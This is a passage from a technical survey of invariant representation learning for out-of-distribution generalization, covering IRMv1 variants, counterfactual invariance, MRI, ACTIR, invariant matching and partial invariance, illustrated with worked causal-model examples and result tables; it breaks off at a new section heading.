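In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) take the weights that minimax REx applies to the risks and apply them to the IRMv1 penalty instead. They first prove that if the training risks add up to at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no IRMv1 penalty, even if it relies on a shortcut.

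The IRMv1 penalty squares an average gradient, so a weighted sum of penalties is not the penalty of a combined distribution. Yoshida and Slavakis fix this by squaring each example's gradient before averaging, which also gives an upper bound on the original penalty. Their mm-IRMv1 method uses the largest weighted sum of the new penalties, with negative weights allowed. Their v-IRMv1 method adds the variance of the new penalties across environments to their sum.

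Unlike the original penalty, the new one is not zero for the causal predictor. In the three-variable model, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, let NY have variance 1 and X1 and N2 both have standard deviation e. Under squared error, the new penalty for predicting Y by X1 is 4e², which is 0.16 when e = 0.2 and 16 when e = 2. For predicting Y by X2, the penalty is 0.19 and 272 at the same values of e. The penalty therefore still favours the cause here, but it also favours predictions closer to zero.

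Yoshida and Slavakis tested a version of this model with five causes and five effects of Y. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, then of the weights on the effects.

| Method | e = 0.2 and 2 | e = 0.2 and 1 | e = 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.80, 0.46 | 1.42, 0.69 |
| v-IRMv1 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.36 | 1.15, 0.58 |
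| mm-IRMv1 | 0.22, 0.13 | 0.22, 0.21 | 1.01, 0.56 |

Extrapolation helps most in the middle column. For the two most similar environments, it reduces the error but doesn't solve the problem. All the true weights on the causes are 1, so a model that ignored the causes would have an error of 1 on them, no worse than any method in the last column.

They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on four image datasets. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 30.9% at test, IRMv1 64.7%, mm-IRMv1 66.8% and v-IRMv1 68.1%. The test set there reverses a relationship between color and label that already varied in training. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM scored 76.7%, ahead of v-IRMv1 at 75.9%, IRMv1 at 75.5% and mm-IRMv1 at 72.7%. A PACS test set contains images in a style absent from training, which no weighting of the training environments can produce.

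## Inputs that are effects of the label, and which invariance then holds (2021–2022)

A penalty can encourage the wrong kind of invariance even if the test environment stays within the range of the training environments. When label frequencies are the same in every environment, label shift causes no conflict, but the conditions a good predictor needs to satisfy may still depend on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

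### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, started from stress tests of language models. A stress test changes something irrelevant in a text, such as the type of cuisine in a restaurant review, and checks whether the prediction changes. Let Z be the irrelevant factor, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the output of a predictor f:

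f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whichever two values of Z we compare

Such a predictor uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect. Nobody observes the same review written under two values of Z, so ordinary data cannot confirm that a predictor meets the definition. But the causal graph implies a weaker condition that data can test, namely that the predictions are independent of Z, either overall or among cases with the same label. The test needs only one environment, provided the data include Z.

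Veitch and colleagues derive the condition for three situations:

- Anticausal data: the label causes the input. A film's star rating Y shapes the text of the review, and so does its genre Z. Then f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.
- Causal data with confounding: the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to Y. The text of a product review affects how many readers find it helpful. Books may get both more positive reviews and more "helpful" votes, which links sentiment Z to helpfulness Y. Then f(X) must be independent of Z.
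- Causal data with selection: the input causes the label, but whether a case enters the dataset depends on Y and Z. Then f(X) must be independent of Z given Y. This case also requires the link to be purely spurious, which means that Z and the part of the input it does not affect contain everything the input reveals about Y.

For a numerical example, let s be the part of the input that Z does not affect. Suppose s, Z and the label Y are each 0 or 1, with both labels equally common. In both the anticausal and the selected data, s matches Y in 75% of cases and Z matches Y in 80%, though in the selected data the selection produces the 80% match. In the confounded data, s and Z are independent, and Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4s + 0.4Z.

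| Data | P(s=1) when Z is 1, 0 | P(s=1) when Y=1 and Z is 1, 0 | Condition that s meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.75 | independent of Z given Y |
| Causal, confounded | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.83 | independent of Z |
| Causal, selected | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.75 | independent of Z given Y |

In the confounded data, s and Z become dependent once the label is known, because a review that readers found helpful despite its negative tone was probably well written. A penalty that compares predictions within each label would therefore discourage using s. In the other two rows, a penalty that ignores the label would discourage using s.

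The wrong penalty can also make a model use Z more. In the anticausal data, the average of s is 0.3 higher when Z = 1, so the score s − 0.3Z has the same average for both values of Z. A model can reduce the penalty by learning this score, but its output then changes whenever Z changes.

When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, fairness researchers call independence from Z demographic parity, and independence from Z given Y equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the graph.

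### What counterfactual invariance guarantees

For anticausal data with fixed label frequencies, changing the link between Y and Z does not change which counterfactually invariant predictor is best. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose source is correlated with the label, explains why. If f(X) is independent of Z given Y, the distribution of predictions for each label does not depend on how often each value of Z occurs with that label. If the label frequencies are also fixed, the risk stays the same.

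For causal data, Veitch and colleagues require the link to be purely spurious. If the link comes from confounding, they also require the hidden cause and the stable part of the input, s, to have separate, additive effects on the label Y. Otherwise the hidden cause could change the effect of s on Y, and no predictor based on s would remain the best.

The best counterfactually invariant predictor is not always the best predictor for the worst case. In one of their examples, the only input is X, which is 1 if Y and Z are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing Z can change X, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore X and is right only half the time if the labels are balanced. Predicting label 1 exactly when X = 1 is always at least that accurate, and it is right 75% of the time if Z is an independent coin flip.

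Satisfying the independence condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance either. Suppose an input equals Z or its opposite, depending on a hidden coin flip. The input is independent of Z, yet changing Z always changes the input. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that, for discrete variables, the predictor is counterfactually invariant in only a measure-zero subset of the causal models that satisfy the required independences.

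### Experiments with the wrong penalty

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with one of two penalties. The marginal penalty compares the distributions of predictions for the two values of Z, and the conditional penalty compares them separately for each label. In the first test, they added one of two meaningless suffixes, chosen by Z, to common words in clothing reviews, and made Z match the review's rating in 30% of cases. They treat these data as anticausal because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. When they swapped the suffixes, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong versions of the marginal penalty also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

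Natural reviews gave a similar pattern. In an anticausal task, the models predicted whether a product was clothing, with the star rating as Z. The researchers tested them by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the models more sensitive to the swaps than training without a penalty did, as the score s − 0.3Z would suggest. In a causal task with confounding, the models predicted helpfulness, and the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed.

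They also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a word such as "not" in the second sentence often goes with the label "contradiction". Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anticausal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model was least accurate, while the marginal penalty did not. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair.

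### Three families of graphs

Invariance penalties are usually applied without a record of Z. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use the environment in place of Z. Their example is a system that detects an eye disease from photographs taken in clinics with different lighting and cameras. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden confounder, which links the label to the irrelevant factors. They prove that the graph must then belong to one of three families, each of which implies a different condition on a counterfactually invariant representation Φ(X).

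| Family | Role of the stable part of the input | Condition | Methods that aim for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | an effect of the label | Φ(X) independent of the environment given Y | matching within each class |
| Confounded outcome | a cause of the label, which the confounder also affects directly | Φ(X) independent of the environment | DANN and other methods that match P(Φ(X)) |
| Confounded descendant | a cause of the label, through which the confounder affects it | Y independent of the environment given Φ(X) | ICP, IRM |

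The classification explains why methods that contradict one another can each succeed on some datasets, but their benefits can differ between families. In the confounded-descendant family, the best predictor based on the stable part is the same in every environment. In the anticausal family, it is the same in every environment if the label frequencies are also the same. In the confounded-outcome family, there may be no stable predictor, because the confounder can alter how the stable part affects the label.

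Colored MNIST can't distinguish the first family from the third. Shape and label have the same joint distribution in every environment, so shape satisfies all three conditions. Colour fails the first and third but satisfies the second, because half the images are red in every environment. A method that only matches P(Φ(X)) can therefore keep colour, which predicts the training labels better than shape does.

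The families give different results when label frequencies vary. Wang and Veitch tested this on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST with four training environments, where the share of one label ranged from 10% to 90%. When the label caused both bits, IRMv1 kept using colour. Their reported scores would give an accuracy of 42.5% in their test environment. Reweighting the examples so that both labels counted equally made IRMv1 predict from shape instead, with 75% accuracy.

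They then reversed the direction, so that the shape bit caused the label and the bit's frequency varied. Plain IRMv1 now found the shape rule, and the reweighted version predicted zero for every input. The weights had broken a stable relationship. Shape matched the label in 75% of cases before weighting, but in 61% in two environments and 72% in the other two afterwards. Balancing the labels thus amounts to an assumption about the causal direction, although many practitioners treat it as harmless.

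### A stable part and a part that adapts

Even when a method finds the right invariant predictor, it discards features that could help in a particular environment. In the Colored MNIST test set, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, so anyone who knew this could reach 90% accuracy, against 75% from shape. Jiang and Veitch designed their method, ACTIR, to keep both kinds of feature. In environment e, it models the log-odds of the label as

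fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑh(X)

Here g is the invariant predictor, h contains the unstable features, and Mₑ is a linear map fitted separately in each environment. The method learns g and h together so that g predicts well alone and g + Mₑh is the best predictor for each environment.

This doesn't yet determine which features belong in g. Jiang and Veitch therefore add a condition from their anticausal graph, in which the label and the irrelevant factors affect separate parts of the input. The graph implies that g(X) and h(X) must be independent given Y, as shape and colour are in Colored MNIST. Full conditional independence is hard to measure, so the method subtracts the mean of h for each label and penalizes only the remaining correlation between g and h. Neither this penalty nor full conditional independence guarantees the right split.

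The table gives test accuracy before and after the researchers adjusted each model's last layer using ten labelled test examples. MAML is a method that trains models to adapt quickly.

| Method | Two-bit data: before, after | Colored MNIST: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0%, 11.6% | 28.2%, 27.3% |
| IRM | 74.9%, 74.3% | 60.0%, 60.2% |
| MAML | 17.1%, 44.0% | 22.2%, 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 74.8%, 89.3% | 70.3%, 85.3% |

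IRM gains nothing from the ten examples, presumably because its representation retains little information about colour. The researchers chose the Colored MNIST settings on a validation environment where colour already disagreed with the label 80% of the time, so the results before adaptation are somewhat optimistic for every method. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, ACTIR scored 77.7% at a new hospital, compared with 71.6% for IRM and 70.8% for ERM.

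Jiang and Veitch also built a case that violates their assumption. The stable input causes the label and also directly affects the unstable input, so the two inputs are no longer independent given the label. ACTIR's accuracy fell to 43.5%, while IRM scored 69.6%. Ten labelled examples raised ACTIR's accuracy to 64.2%, still below IRM's.

### Fixing the mean prediction for each label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, swap the roles of prediction and label in IRM's condition. The two constraints, which must hold for every pair of environments e and e′, are

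IRM: Eₑ[Y | f(X)] = Eₑ′[Y | f(X)]

MRI: Eₑ[f(X) | Y] = Eₑ′[f(X) | Y]

MRI is their name for the reversed condition. It resembles matching P(f(X)|Y), but compares only means.

MRI's advantage over IRM appears in their simplified versions, MRI-v1 and IRMv1. Under squared error, IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty requires Eₑ[f·Y] = Eₑ[f²] in each environment. A predictor can satisfy this equation in every environment even if both sides change between environments. MRI-v1 instead requires Eₑ[f·Y] to be the same number in every environment, which follows from the MRI condition if P(Y) is fixed.

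Huh and Baidya illustrate the failure with labels that are directions on a circle. A stable input equals the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise random. A spurious input does so with probability 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 at test. With weights a on the stable input and b on the spurious one, the candidates are:

| a, b | Passes IRMv1? | Passes MRI-v1? | Mean training risk | Test risk |
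|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0 | yes | yes | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.67, 0.24 | yes | no | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.67, −0.24 | yes | no | 0.71 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the third row because its training risk is the lowest. MRI-v1 requires 0.75a + b = 0.75a + 0.8b, so b must be zero. The predictors that satisfy this constraint form a straight line, on which the risk has a single minimum at a = 0.75. IRMv1's four solutions are isolated points, and gradient descent can get stuck at any of them, including the all-zero predictor.

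The guarantee for MRI-v1 covers linear predictors when the inputs are an invertible linear mixture of stable features and spurious features Z_s. There must be more training environments than spurious features, and the averages Eₑ[Z_s·Y] must vary across environments in enough independent directions. The theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires the same number of environments, but the MRI-v1 guarantee does not require Gaussian features or a binary label.

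In experiments with images of the same kind, a network trained with IRMv1 as an ordinary penalty had a test risk of 1.00, the same as predicting zero everywhere, while one trained with MRI-v1 had a risk of 0.54. A different optimization method, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training, lowered these risks to 0.62 and 0.46, so part of IRMv1's failure came from the original optimizer. A network trained without spurious correlations also had a risk of 0.46. With the new optimizer, the two methods were about equally accurate on Colored MNIST, at 66% and 65%. Neither was significantly better than ERM on two collections of natural photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita.

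Huh and Baidya say that the data can be causal or anticausal, as long as P(Y) and the distribution of the stable features are the same in every environment. We can check this with the three-variable model, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. All noise variances start at 1. In the last row, Y causes X1 instead, with X1 = Y/2 plus noise, and the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5.

| What changes | Full MRI condition allows | MRI-v1 allows |
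|---|---|---|
| X2 = Y + N2 becomes 2Y + N2 | multiples of X1 | multiples of X1 |
| Variance of N2 rises to 4 | any linear predictor | any linear predictor |
| Variance of N1 rises to 4 | multiples of X2 | multiples of X2 − X1 |
| Variance of Y rises, arrow reversed | any linear predictor | multiples of X2 − 2·X1 |

In the first row, the method works in both directions because with normal variables both arrows can produce the same joint distribution of X1 and Y. In the second row, the method has no effect and gives the same model as ERM, although IRM would select X1. In the third row, a true cause undergoes covariate shift, and the full condition rejects the cause and keeps its effect. Reversing the arrow protects the full condition, but not MRI-v1, from a change in P(Y). The method needs a stable joint distribution of the label and the good features, which is a stronger requirement than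 a particular causal direction.

### When the graph is unknown

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for all the graphs they consider. In their algorithm, CACM, the user specifies how each recorded attribute relates to the label, and the algorithm applies the matching penalty. They tested it on small NORB, a set of images of toys, with lighting that depended on the type of toy. The right condition, independence from lighting given both the label and the environment, gave 85.4% accuracy. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7%, on the environment alone 76.2%, and on neither 72.7%.

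Enforcing the right condition also requires the right data. On Colored MNIST, CACM scored 70.4% when given each image's colour. Two methods that match representations within each label, but across environments instead of colours, scored 29.4% and 30.8%, no better than ERM's 30.9%. Shape also satisfies the condition these two methods enforce, so the recorded colours probably account for much of CACM's advantage. The researchers chose every method's settings using data that followed the test distribution.

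Kaur and colleagues also give a way to infer the type of link from data. It assumes that all relevant attributes are on record, that they are all linked to the label in the same way, and that the distribution of the label's causes is the same in every environment:

1. If Y is independent of the environment given the attributes, the link comes from selection.
2. If not, but X is independent of the environment given the attributes and Y, the label causes the attributes.
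3. Otherwise, the link comes from confounding.

If the distribution of the causes varies between environments, the data can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to specify which one applies. People often know enough to do this, for instance that annotators wrote sentences to fit a label, even when nobody could draw the full causal graph.

Data augmentation can avoid the choice. Wang and Veitch prove that requiring a model to treat all altered copies of an input alike yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor under all three families, provided the copies cover every value of the irrelevant factors and change nothing else. Real augmentations rarely meet these conditions. For example, recolouring a photograph of a bird can change which species it shows.

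Later methods still make causal assumptions. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, present ACIA, which doesn't need a complete causal model but assumes that the label and the environment both cause the input. It first learns features that include the environment's influence, then compresses them into a representation whose mean for each label is similar across environments. ACIA scored 84.4% on Camelyon17, against 65.5% for the best competing method they tested. Its 99% on Colored MNIST must come from an easier version, since the random label flips in the standard one limit accuracy to 90% in any environment. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, argues for a different notion of invariance that assumes a stable label mechanism but makes no further structural assumptions.

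Other recent work tries to recover the graph. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) varies the distribution of the variables that have no causes of their own, and looks for inputs that, when conditioned on, leave a variable's distribution fixed. These should be its direct causes. As with ICP, a larger set that includes an effect can also pass, so the test has to favour the smaller set. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves a result like Montagna's, that two additional environments are enough to identify the graph if there are no causal loops and every mechanism stays the same. The same assumptions also identify counterfactual outcomes, which a direct check of counterfactual invariance would need. Both methods start from a list of measured variables. An image is a grid of pixels, so someone would first have to extract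 variables such as shape and colour, and the invariance penalty is itself meant to separate those.

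## A label mechanism that itself changes (2022–2026)

In the cases so far, the equation that produces the label from its causes has differed between environments only in its noise. The effect of a cause can also differ. For example, turning a heater's dial up one step may warm a small room by two degrees but a large one by only one. This is concept shift in the label's mechanism, and it removes the stable relationship that IRM and ICP are designed to find.

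### When the effect of a cause changes

In the three-variable model, let the weight on X1 depend on the environment e:

Y = θₑX1 + NY

X2 = Y + N2

Suppose that all noise variances are 1, that X1 is the only input, and that θₑ is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. For any representation Φ(X1), the mean of Y given Φ is θₑ times the mean of X1 given Φ, so the environments agree only where the mean of X1 given Φ is zero. A constant and the absolute value of X1 both meet this condition, but the best prediction from either is zero. IRM therefore rules out every representation of X1 that would help predict Y.

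IRMv1 behaves the same way. For the predictor aX1, the gradient it penalizes is 2a(a − θₑ), which is zero in both environments only when a = 0. As the penalty weight rises from 0 to 1, the best coefficient falls from the ERM value of 1.5 to 1.31. It then jumps to 0.19 and approaches zero as the weight grows further. V-REx gives the same coefficient as ERM, because the predictor with a = 1.5 has a risk of 1.25 in both environments.

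The next table adds X2 as an input and shows what each method selects with a very large penalty.

| Values of θ in training | ERM | V-REx | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.67·X1 + 0.56·X2 | 0.67·X1 + 0.56·X2 | 0.37·X1 − 0.14·X2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75·X1 + 0.63·X2 | X2 | zero |
| 1 and −1 | 0.67·X2 | 0.67·X2 | 0.67·X2 |

In the first row, IRMv1's predictor has a total risk of 6.86, barely below the 7 from always predicting zero. In the second, a predictor has the same risk at all three values of θ only if its coefficient on X2 is 1. The predictor with the lowest risk under that constraint doesn't use X1, so V-REx drops the cause, X1, and keeps the effect, X2. In the third, X2 and Y have the same joint distribution in both environments only because 1 and −1 have the same square. Full IRM therefore accepts X2 and rejects X1. ICP is more conservative and, with enough data, rejects every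 set in the first two rows. In the third, it accepts the empty set and so returns no causes.

Discarding the cause can be the right decision. If X1 is the only input and θ could be anywhere between −k and k at test time, the worst-case risk of the predictor aX1 is (|a| + k)² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0. Doing better requires some information about θ in the test environment.

### How restrictive a fixed mechanism is

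Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call the usual premise the fixed mechanism assumption. It is milder than assuming covariate shift, because P(Y|X) may still change if X includes effects of Y. Patel (2026) makes the same assumption and calls it standard.

Montagna defends the assumption of fixed mechanisms with examples from genetics. Several studies in that field model disabling a gene as a change in some variables' distributions that leaves every causal function intact. This is plausible when an experimenter chose the intervention and knows that it did not target Y. But these studies assume that the functions stay fixed, so they are not independent evidence for that assumption.

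The assumption that the label mechanism stays fixed is harder to defend for observational data. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, think it reasonable to assume that every variable in such data changes somewhat, especially the label. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, point to language, where the same expression can have different connotations in different communities. But as Jalaldoust notes, no rule applied to the training data can control the risk at test unless something connects the training and test environments. Anyone who drops the fixed mechanism therefore has to assume some other connection between them.

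### Partial invariance

Choraria and colleagues replace it with knowledge of which environments are alike. In their main example, the label has one stable cause and one whose effect changes sign:

Y = X1 + cₑX2 + NY, where cₑ is 1 or −1

X3 = Y + N3

If the variances of X1, X2 and NY also change between environments, IRM keeps only X1. When those variances are all 1, using X1 alone has a risk of 2, while X1 + cₑX2 has a risk of 1. The proposed remedy, P-IRM, applies IRM within a group of environments that share the same cₑ. X2 is then invariant within the group, and the changing variances still show that X3 is an effect. The user has to know which group the test environment belongs to, so P-IRM is not designed to protect against every possible environment, as IRM is.

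A theorem covers the case where the grouping is imperfect. Suppose there are c causes, and someone can identify the environments whose weights differ from those of a reference environment on at most δ causes. One cause of interest has k possible weights, and each of the other unstable causes has more than αk, with α > 1. The probability that all n selected environments share the reference weight on the cause of interest is then at least

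(p/(p + 1))ⁿ, where p = (c − 1 − δ)α/δ

With 101 causes, δ = 5 and α = 2, p is 38, so ten environments all match with probability at least 0.77. Without such information, the work needed to find the right group grows exponentially with the number of environments.

Choraria and colleagues tested P-IRM on house prices. They treated each decade of construction as an environment and used houses built between 1970 and 2010 as the test set. One version trains only on the more recent training decades. The other minimizes risk on all the training decades but applies the invariance penalty only to the recent ones. The table gives mean squared errors for standardized prices.

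| Method | Decades used | Average error | Worst test decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| P-IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| P-IRM | all, penalty on 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Dropping the oldest houses helps ERM almost as much on average, so most of that gain comes from the choice of data. The penalty makes a clearer difference in the worst decade. On photographs of cats and dogs in unfamiliar settings, P-IRM averaged about 73%, compared with 62% for ERM and up to 69% for ERM on the selected data. However, the results varied widely between runs. In labelling terms in scientific papers, the best version scored 81.2%, against 80.0% for ERM and 79.5% for IRM.

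The researchers also concede that ERM would probably beat both IRM and P-IRM if all the inputs were known causes of the label. The argument for using a penalty depends on the inputs also including effects of the label or other spurious features.

### The invariant matching property

Unlabelled inputs from the test environment can reveal θ if they include an effect of the label. In the model with Y = θₑX1 + NY and X2 = Y + N2, the best predictions within an environment are

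E[Y | X1, X2] = ½θₑX1 + ½X2

E[X2 | X1] = θₑX1

Both contain the same unknown term, so substituting the second line into the first gives

E[Y | X1, X2] = ½·E[X2 | X1] + ½X2

The coefficients no longer depend on the environment. In a new environment, we regress X2 on X1, which needs no labels, and put the slope into this formula as θ. If the slope is 5, the prediction is 2.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Its risk is 0.5, the lowest possible, even if θ never exceeded 2 in training.

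Du and Xiang call such a relation an invariant matching property. They introduced it in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (2022) and extended it in the longer paper from the same year. In general form it is

Eₑ[Y | X_S] = λ·Eₑ[X_k | X_R] + η·X

Here S and R are sets of inputs, X_k is an input outside R, and λ and η are the same in every environment. The expectations are best linear predictions, so the variables don't have to be normally distributed.

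Two training environments are enough to find λ and η if the regression of X_k on X_R differs between them. With only one environment, the predicted value of X2 is a fixed multiple of X1, so a regression can't separate their coefficients.

Y must have at least one direct effect among the inputs, since otherwise the test inputs contain no information about θ. If the mechanisms of other inputs change too, Du and Xiang require a direct effect whose own equation stays fixed and that is not a descendant of a changed effect. Suppose θ is 5 at test but the equation for X2 has become 2Y + N2. The slope of X2 on X1 is then 10, the formula predicts 5·X1 + 0.5·X2, and the risk is 25.25, hardly better than the 26 from predicting zero. The slope would also be 10 if θ were 10 and the equation for X2 had not changed, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The variance of X2 around the regression line is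 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the formula uses only the slope.

The formula also fails when the variance of NY changes, because the best weight on X2 depends on that variance. The simpler relation E[Y | X1] = E[X2 | X1] still holds, so the slope of X2 on X1 gives the right coefficient for predicting Y from its cause alone.

In practice the user doesn't know which inputs to match, so the algorithm tries every combination of k, R and S. With 15 inputs there are about 143 million combinations, so Du and Xiang suggest selecting a smaller set of inputs first. In simulations with nine variables, they shifted the weights in the equation for Y by up to 2 in training and up to 10 at test. Their method outperformed ordinary regression, while two earlier invariance-based methods did not.

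They also predicted daily COVID-19 cases, training on five cities in the western United States and testing on eight other cities and counties. Their method's average squared error was 0.117 in the four places with fewer cases and 0.506 in the other four, compared with 0.168 and 0.554 for ordinary regression. It beat ordinary regression in five of the eight places, and much of its advantage in the first group came from Manhattan. Stabilized regression, which searches for sets of inputs with a stable relationship to the label, found none at the 5% level. This is consistent with a change in the label's mechanism, although the search could have failed for other reasons.

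### Label separation

The matching property is a relation between linear predictions of a numerical label. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend the idea to classes. Their condition, environment-label separation, is that the probability of each class y has the form

Pₑ(Y=y | X_S=x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so labelled training data can determine it. The function ψₑ changes between environments but doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate it.

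With two classes, one effect of the label is sufficient. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the mean of that effect in each class when the other inputs equal x, and let p be the unknown probability of the first class in the test environment. The mean of the effect at x, over both classes, is

m(x) = g₁(x)·p + g₂(x)·(1 − p)

so p = (m(x) − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x)).

Suppose that at some value of x the effect has mean 2 in the first class and 0 in the second, in every training environment. If its mean among test cases with the same x is 1.4, the first class has probability 1.4/2 = 0.7 at that x. The calculation uses only the two class means from training, so the first class's probability in training doesn't affect it. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift solves the same kind of equation once for the whole population, whereas this method solves it separately at each x.

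Goddard and Xiang prove that separation holds for L classes under these conditions:

- At least L − 1 direct effects of the label have equations and noise distributions that never change.
- The set S contains all other causes of those effects and no descendants of the label.
- The class means of the effects, with a row of ones added, form an invertible matrix at every x. With two classes, this means that g₁(x) and g₂(x) differ.

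The label's mechanism may change in any way, and the label may have hidden causes as long as they don't also directly influence the chosen effects. The second condition matters because without it, an effect's mean within a class could depend on a cause left out of S, and that cause's distribution may change.

The method needs a batch of test inputs, so it can't classify a lone case from a new environment. In the example, if the effect has noise variance 1 within each class, an estimate of p from 100 test cases at the same x has a standard error of about 0.07. With class means of 1.1 and 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. The method uses the effect only to estimate p, so the classifier gives every case with the same x the same probability, even though a case's own value of the effect might provide more information about its class.

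The algorithm chooses the effects and the set S by minimizing an estimate of the test error plus a penalty. The estimate comes from the method's own class probabilities, so it can be too low when those probabilities are wrong. The penalty compares the effects' mean residuals across training environments, so it can't show whether the effects keep the same equations at test. If the first class's mean in the example were 1.6 at test instead of 2, the true probability would be 0.875, but the method would still return 0.7. When there are fewer than L − 1 suitable effects, a variant assumes that the class probabilities follow a logistic model and fits it to the available effects.

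In the simulations, the weights in the label's equation were between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 at test, and the means of the causes also changed sign. With two classes and one unchanged effect, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, whether it used linear regressions or small neural networks. An ordinary neural network scored about 45%. Stabilized regression scored about 50%, usually because it accepted no inputs and could only guess. With two to six classes, the method still did best, but its accuracy fell when only one effect was available.

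The simulation favoured the method because the simulated effects had exactly the stable equations that the theory requires. But the invertibility condition did not hold everywhere. Each class mean was a different linear function of the causes, so with two classes the means were equal wherever those functions crossed. The high accuracy suggests that such exceptions do little harm if few cases lie near them.

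Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from a coloured lamp passes through polarizers to sensors. The task was to predict which of three brightness levels the lamp's green component had. Three environments restricted the brightness to a low, medium or high range, and each served in turn as the test environment. The neural-network version had the highest accuracy in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network averaged at most 50% on the low and high environments and 25% on the medium one, and stabilized regression also did poorly.

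This test uses real measurements but a simpler kind of shift. The experimenters set the brightness directly and changed only its range, so the environments differed in how often each brightness occurred, not in how other variables determined it. The evidence that the method works when the effect of the causes changes comes from the simulations.

### A few labelled cases from the target

Labelled cases from the target environment can test a relationship directly, so it no longer has to be exactly invariant. Suppose X1 is the only input and training gives θ = 1, but the true value in the target is 1 + d. Keeping the old coefficient adds d² to the risk, while a new regression on n labelled target cases adds about 1/n. With 100 cases, the old coefficient is better on average if θ has changed by less than 0.1.

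It is hard to tell which predictor is better from the same few cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this problem for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They use causal knowledge to list M sets of inputs that may be invariant, and fit one predictor for each set on the large source dataset. In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer in a new population. One symptom looks different there because of skin tone, and nobody knows whether a second symptom has changed too. The candidate sets are the causes of the cancer alone and the causes plus the second symptom. If the second symptom hasn't changed, the larger set predicts better.

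A candidate's margin is the difference between its target risk and that of the best candidate. If every margin is larger than about log(M)/n, there is enough source data, and the input distributions are not too different, the procedure can match the best candidate and avoid doing worse than training on the target cases alone. In favourable cases with d inputs, it then needs a number of labelled target cases proportional to d, however small the desired excess risk ε, while learning from the target alone takes a number proportional to d/ε.

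If the margin is smaller than about log(M)/n, no algorithm can reliably identify the better candidate, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. Ordinary cross-validation may need a much larger margin, of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the best procedure can use 100 target cases to distinguish candidates whose risks differ by 0.01, while cross-validation may need a difference of 0.1.

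Kostin and colleagues also show that, in linear causal models, large changes in the mechanisms produce large margins. A few labels are therefore most useful when some candidates have become badly wrong. When the changes are small, the candidates are harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does less harm.

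## Noise that depends on the input when the causes shift (2024–2026)

Even when the label's mechanism never changes, its causes can predict it better in one environment than in another. This happens when the label is harder to predict for some inputs and the environments contain those inputs in different proportions. Suppose the room temperature is less predictable at high heater settings, equally so in every building, and one building uses high settings more often. Unlike the draughts in the earlier section on noise, this leaves P(Y|causes) the same in every building and changes only the distribution of the causes. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) call this an invariant covariate shift in *Weighted Risk Invariance*.

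### How the risks become unequal

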